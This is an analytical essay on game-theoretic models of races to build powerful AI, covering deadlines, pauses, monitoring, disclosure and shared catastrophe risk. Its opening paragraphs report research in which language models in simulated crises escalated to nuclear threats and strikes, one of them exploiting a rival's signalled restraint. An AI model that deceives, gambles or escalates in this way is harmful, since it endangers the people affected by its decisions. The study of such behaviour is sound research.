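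GPT-5.2's timing resembles the late gamble that theory predicts for a player who is behind and knows the end date. In a game of 12 turns, Claude Sonnet 4 held a large territorial advantage in turn 11 and interpreted its opponent's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns before launching a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. The simulation's rule for random accidents turned that campaign into full nuclear war. Half of the games with a deadline finished within two turns of the deadline. With an uncertain end, a player who waited this long would risk the game ending before they acted.

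Payne acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of a deadline, because only particular scenarios had one. One of these scenarios concerned the survival of a regime, and such high stakes could lead to escalation whatever the time limit. He still attributes the change mainly to the deadlines, because each model behaved in a recognisable way across different scenarios. This is plausible, but there were too few games to establish it. The games with a deadline were also shorter, so the short horizon could have caused the change, rather than the known end. None of the games had a random end with known odds, which would match the AI race.

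An open end did not restrain every model. Claude Sonnet 4 typically escalated to about 850, the level of a strategic nuclear threat, with or without a deadline. It won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 that had no deadline, partly because GPT-5.2 repeatedly signalled that it would hold back and then did.

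## What the results imply for races to build powerful technologies

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their laboratory race is simplified and short. Real races to develop AI involve many companies and governments, which don't know exactly what their rivals can do and must consider regulators and their own reputations. These differences can weaken or even remove the restraining effect of an uncertain end date.

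### What changes outside the laboratory

In the game, a lead of half a step wins 100 points, but AI developers sell products throughout the race and several can earn money at once, so a company in second place may still do well. If each new model brings only a few months of extra sales, the competition is closer to the contests of Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth, which had a new prize in every round. Retaliation works better there, because a defector has no lasting lead to protect it.

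States may face something closer to a single prize. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study military technologies that could suddenly give one state a large advantage. They measure how much a lead matters with a number m, which they call decisiveness. A state that outperforms its rival by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)). A lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the rule approaches that of the laboratory race, where any lead wins.

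Players in the laboratory also see exactly when a rival turns Unsafe. An AI developer can see the products its rivals release but not the tests they skip, and can only guess at their safety work from their progress. Suppose Safe work produces a breakthrough in 40% of quarters and Unsafe work in 60%, and a firm initially thinks its rival is equally likely to be doing either. To become 90% sure that the rival is Unsafe, the firm would need to see six more quarters with a breakthrough than without one. If the rival really is Unsafe, this takes 30 quarters on average, or seven and a half years. Leaks and former employees would speed this up, but a firm that judged by progress alone would retaliate much too late.

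An AI developer cannot know the chance that its race will end this year. Suppose a firm thinks the chance is either 5% every year or 35% every year, with both equally likely, so its first estimate is 20%. If the race is still going after five years, the 5% figure becomes much more likely, and the estimate falls to 9%. Under the five-round rule, it would still be 20%. Quiet years can therefore make the end seem farther away and future retaliation more important, while a sudden advance can do the opposite.

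The companies also influence when the race ends. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which raises both total speed and the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives. Competition therefore shortens this kind of race, but it can't shorten one that ends on the roll of a die. A regulator or a large customer could still end an AI race from outside, so the end of a real race probably depends on both the firms and outside events.

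### When a setback harms everyone

A setback in the laboratory race destroys only the earnings of the player who suffers it, but a failure of powerful AI could also harm rivals and people outside the race. Making a setback wipe out both players' earnings would not by itself reduce the main temptation in the game, which is to turn Unsafe against a Safe rival. A player who does this wins the race and already bears the risk of their own setback, so they lose nothing more if the rival's earnings disappear too.

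Shared harm does make second place less safe. Suppose the maximum private risk is 0.9 and the rival is Unsafe in every round. By the published rules, a player who starts Safe and then copies the rival earns 16.6 points. If the rival's setback also destroyed this player's earnings, it would earn only 1.7. Whether it should be Unsafe from the start then depends on how disasters happen:

| If both players are always Unsafe | Expected points each | Better reply to an Unsafe rival |
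|---|---|---|
| One event decides whether both lose everything | 6.8 | Unsafe from the start |
| Each player has a separate 90% chance of ruining both | 0.7 | Safe at first, then copy |

When a single event decides the outcome, a second reckless player adds no danger, so the first player's recklessness gives the second a reason to be reckless too.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyses a model with this feature. His opening example is the fear among physicists in the 1940s that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and looser restrictions make the technology more powerful. If the loosest choice exceeds a threshold that nobody knows, a catastrophe occurs and every player loses 1 point. Otherwise, one player wins a prize worth π.

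A player with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival can improve its chance of winning by relaxing them to that rival's level, without adding to the danger. In any equilibrium where players do not randomise, all of them therefore choose the same level of restriction, even if they value winning differently. The player who values winning most determines which levels can be equilibria. Dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium, because a player who is careful alone gives up some chance of winning and makes nobody safer.

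In Polborn's numerical example, where the danger rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1/(1 + N²(1 + π/N)/((N − 1)απ))

where N is the number of players and α measures how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. The next table applies this formula to players who dislike a catastrophe ten times as much as they like winning (π = 0.1).

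| Number of players | Catastrophe, α = 3 | Catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A lone developer would have no reason to take this risk. The worst case is a race between two developers, because with more developers a slightly more powerful technology is less likely to beat all the others.

Only the size of the loss, which is far greater than the prize, restrains Polborn's players. The laboratory race has no comparable loss. In a known nine-round race at a maximum risk of 0.9, a player who switches to Unsafe in the last round against a Safe rival gains about 40 points on average and accepts a 10% chance of a setback. A setback would have to take a further 404 points from the player, four times the prize, to cancel that gain, or about 4,500 points at a maximum risk of 0.1. The game's results therefore apply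 better to a failed product than to a disaster the developer might not survive.

### How far apart beliefs about the end can be

In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues cited a survey in which experts gave AI an even chance of surpassing people at all job tasks by 2060. In the same year, according to Polborn, 42% of the chief executives surveyed at a Yale summit said that AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. The answers are not directly comparable, because the experts were estimating even odds and the executives were saying only what could happen. Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2026, so they are a poor guide to when AGI is likely now. But they suggest how differently two well-informed groups can judge the time left.

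Such a difference affects what a company thinks is worth starting. Suppose one firm thinks the race has an even chance of ending within seven years, while its rival thinks it has an even chance of ending within 37. If both assume that the chance of it ending is the same each year, the first firm puts the chance that it ends within three years at 26%, and the second puts it at 5%. The second firm can plan a three-year safety programme with some confidence, but the first may see the same programme as a gamble.

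Forecasting when AGI will arrive is also different from forecasting when the race will end. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957 and the United States launched its own four months later, but their competition in space continued. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, seven years after its first atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union followed in 1953. A company could reach AGI and still have to compete for customers, or it could win the market with a less capable system years earlier.

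People may not agree that AGI has arrived. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by AI and security specialists, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. In theory, a known end undermines cooperation only if the players recognise the same last round. Rivals who can't agree on what counts as AGI are unlikely to agree on which round is the last, even if they have all read the same forecast.

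Participants can also keep racing after the race has lost its purpose. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

### Whether a near end makes a race more dangerous

People often infer that short timelines mean more risk, and the earlier models give this some support. When the end is near, a rival has less time to respond, and the prize matters more relative to ordinary earnings. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a lead may become more decisive as researchers learn what works.

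Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible soon. The United States then greatly increased its spending, which reached 0.4% of its national income by 1944, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that safety got a smaller share of the effort. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which could explain both the later secrecy and the haste, so this history is weak evidence that being close to a technology itself makes people take risks.

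How soon a technology will arrive is also separate from how decisive an early lead is. If engineers know exactly how to build something, an early lead is worth a lot even when the work will take 20 years. But a breakthrough that could come next month may depend mostly on luck, in which case cutting corners gains little.

The opposing argument is that safety work becomes more valuable when its results will soon be needed. Suppose a firm can give up 1 point to run a safety test that lowers the risk of disaster by two percentage points, and the firm would lose 100 points in a disaster. Because the technology keeps changing, the test is useful for only one year. If the race has a 20% chance of ending that year, the test is worth 0.4 points on average, so the firm should skip it. If the chance is 60%, the test is worth 1.2 points, so the firm should run it.

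Slow research becomes less attractive when the race is likely to end soon. A safety programme that takes three years has a 51% chance of being ready before the race ends if the race has a 20% chance of ending each year, but only a 6% chance if the yearly chance is 60%. A firm that expects an early end may therefore do more testing and less basic research on safety, or it may neglect both if it thinks a rival's technology will be the one that matters.

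In the Brussels experiment on collective risk, people paid for precautions earlier when the end was uncertain. Paying didn't make them fall behind a rival, whereas an AI developer may have to take engineers and computing power away from its main project to take precautions. A near end makes a race more dangerous if it raises the reward for speed more than it raises the value of precautions, and none of the experiments has measured both effects together.

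### Models that put the uncertainty elsewhere

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states race to build a technology and may not know how capable they are. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which reduces its performance by s. The winner deploys its technology and causes a disaster for both states with probability 1 − s. Each state values a disaster at 0, winning without a disaster at 1, and a rival's successful deployment at 1 − η, where η is enmity.

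Suppose that both states know each other's capabilities and that any lead in performance is decisive. The more capable state then wins, but it is only as safe as its lead allows. Its safety equals its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.9 is enough for complete safety, while a lead of 0.45 leaves a 50% risk of disaster and a lead of 0.09 leaves a 90% risk.

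If each state knows only its own capability, a capable state can be careful because it is probably ahead and doesn't find out when a rival is close. Secrecy is therefore safer when small leads are decisive. When they are less decisive, openness is safer, because a weak state has little reason to cut corners once it learns how far behind it is. In one of the paper's examples, with η at 0.9, the safer policy changes when m is about 6. Risk is at least as low when states don't know even their own capabilities as when each knows only its own, though few real states would know so little.

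They also consider races in which the loser tests its technology too, so the overall risk depends on both states. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. With η at 0.9 and both states equally important, safety can fall by up to 45% when neither knows its own capability.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A state can wait for better knowledge, but its rival may act first. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it uses the technology even before catching up, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up. In the decisive race of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the risk is highest when the two rivals are level.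 The two models therefore have different implications for whether helping a laggard makes a race safer.

Stafford and colleagues also warn about risk compensation, in which people use a technology more boldly because it is safer. A safety improvement can lead states to deploy a powerful version of the technology that they would otherwise have left alone. This can cancel the benefit of the improvement or even increase the overall risk.

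Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms make the race more dangerous, although Polborn, a co-author, had found the opposite a year earlier. In his 2025 model, restrictions use no resources and no firm can finish early, so an extra rival only makes it harder to win by being slightly more reckless. In the later model, firms compete to be first and must take resources away from safety to do so. AI developers also compete to be first, so the later model seems the better guide to how the number of firms affects risk.

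| Model | What players may not know | When risk is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Rivals' capabilities, and sometimes their own | Small leads are decisive and the rivals know they are close |
| Stafford and colleagues | When they will learn to make the technology safe | Rivals are very hostile and a capable laggard is just behind |
| Polborn | How powerful a technology has to be to cause a catastrophe | Two rivals compete and power is decisive |
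| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Who will reach AGI first | Many firms share the industry's resources |

In all four models, players take too much risk under some conditions, and this result does not depend on their knowing which round is last. AI developers may therefore have strong reasons to cut corners even if they never know when their race will end.

### Pauses with a date and pauses with a condition

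In 2023, prominent AI researchers and others called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. A pause of "at least six months" has a minimum length but no fixed end, much like the five-round rule.

A fixed end date for a pause would bring back the last-round problem. If every firm may resume on 1 July, a firm that secretly resumes in the last week of June has little to fear, because its rivals can only respond by resuming a few days early. The threat to abandon the pause weakens as the date approaches, so the pause would need inspections or fines to hold. If a pause instead has a 20% chance of ending each month, a firm that breaks it at any point risks losing an expected four more months of mutual restraint. This comparison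 is inferred from the theory of repeated games, and nobody has tested it with real pauses.

Ending a pause on a condition can also give firms a reason to do safety work. In a race to a finish line, Unsafe work brings the end closer, but when a pause lasts until firms pass certain safety tests, safety work does. The condition has to be hard to fake, and a firm that is ahead must not be able to prolong the pause by failing on purpose.

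Another inference is that firms that are behind have a particular reason to object to pauses. The laggard in the earlier example, which needed three Unsafe rounds to overtake a Safe rival, had a 64% chance of getting them if it started at once. If both firms pause for three rounds but the race can still end during the pause, perhaps because a customer chooses a supplier, that chance falls to 33%. If the pause also suspended the competition for that customer, the chance would stay at 64%.

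A firm might promise to slow down only while it has a clear lead. In the decisive race of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a leader that knows how far ahead it is already becomes more careful as its lead grows. The promise would therefore add little, and it would lapse when rivals were close and the risk was highest. It could still be useful if rivals doubted that the leader would slow down without it.

An unconditional commitment may work better. If one company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, according to an article on the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (UChicago Harris, 2026). Two of them work at UChicago Harris, a public policy school. The result comes from a model and differs from the laboratory race, where a player who is always Safe gives its rival the chance to win by half a step. One likely reason is that a catastrophe in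 the AGI model hurts every firm.

The article also offers an explanation of why some leaders of AI companies call for stronger regulation while investing billions in development. A company may want to put more into safety but be unwilling to do so alone. A rule for the whole industry would let it slow down without falling behind its competitors, so it could support regulation without being either public-spirited or hypocritical.

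### Monitoring, disclosure and sharing the prize

Fernández Domingos and Han name transparency, commitment, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdown as extensions for future experiments. Their own experiment tested none of them.

Monitoring has to be fast relative to how soon the race is likely to end. If rivals need three months to discover that a firm has turned Unsafe, and the race has a 20% chance of ending each year, there is about a 5% chance that it ends before they can respond. If the 20% chance is per month, that rises to 49%. Even a quick response leaves the defector with its lead, so inspectors would ideally notice preparations for Unsafe work, such as a large training run without the agreed tests. These points are inferences from the game's rules.

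Models of disclosing rivals' positions have given mixed results. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure helps when small leads are not decisive and can do harm when they are. They also describe a case in which secrecy did harm. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States rushed to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented some of this buildup, although one case can't show how often disclosure would help.

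A leader can also share knowledge in return for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcement if both sides would rather keep it than race. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A leading AI developer might share its safety methods or access to its models with a rival that agrees not to build a more dangerous system.

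Sharing the prize can reduce the temptation to cut corners, but the split matters. In the last round of a known nine-round race with a maximum risk of 0.9, Unsafe remains the best reply to a Safe rival unless the winner gets at most about 55 of the 100 points and the loser gets the rest. At a maximum risk of 0.6, the limit is about 53 points. At 0.1, Unsafe is still the best reply even with an equal split, because it also earns more in the round itself.

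These figures, calculated from the published rules, assume that the loser's share is guaranteed. In the contests of Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth, dividing the prize in proportion to spending did not make people spend less, because spending more still earned a larger share. Polborn's results are also the same whether players compete for the whole prize or for shares of it. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a guaranteed share corresponds to lower enmity, which never reduces safety and often increases it. Companies could write such a guarantee into a contract, but it is harder to see how states would divide a military advantage.

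Regulators who want to restrain all firms need to know how long the race will last, how risky it is and how much firms gain from speed, which they usually don't know early in a technology's development. Han proposes avoiding this problem by sanctioning only firms that break a voluntary safety pledge. His proposal is based on models, and someone would still have to check whether firms had kept their pledges.

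### The case against slowing down

Many people who accept that the race is dangerous still oppose slowing down, because they expect others to continue. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". The Perry World House collection also describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI, but it proposes new arrangements, including a cartel that would separate military from civilian uses. RAND's mathematical model of the choice between accelerating and holding back suggests that countries' incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

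The race models give this view some support. A leader that slows down alone may let its rival get dangerously close. In the decisive race of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with η at 0.9, halving the lead from 0.45 to 0.225 raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%. In Polborn's model, a catastrophe is no less likely when only one player tightens its restrictions.

Some ways of slowing down may also be counterproductive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few firms, giving each more resources can lower the risk of catastrophe, because the firms spend part of the increase on safety. In that case, limits on computing power could delay AGI but make it more dangerous. And when the danger is small, as in the innovation zone of Han and colleagues, a delay mainly postpones the benefits of the technology.

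*Against racing to AGI* argues that international cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would bring most of the benefits people expect from racing at much lower risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also show why universal racing is weak evidence that racing is worthwhile. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for it, because dropping out would give up its chance of winning without protecting it from a catastrophe.

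Much of the disagreement depends on whether people mean one player slowing down or all of them. In Polborn's two-player case with α = 30 and π = 0.1, each player has an expected payoff of −0.39 if both race. If only one gives up all risk, the probability of a catastrophe stays at 42% and that player's expected payoff falls to −0.42. If both give up all risk, neither faces a catastrophe and each has an expected payoff of 0.05. But either could then improve its chance of winning by relaxing its restrictions slightly, so the two would need a way to monitor each other and penalize breaches.
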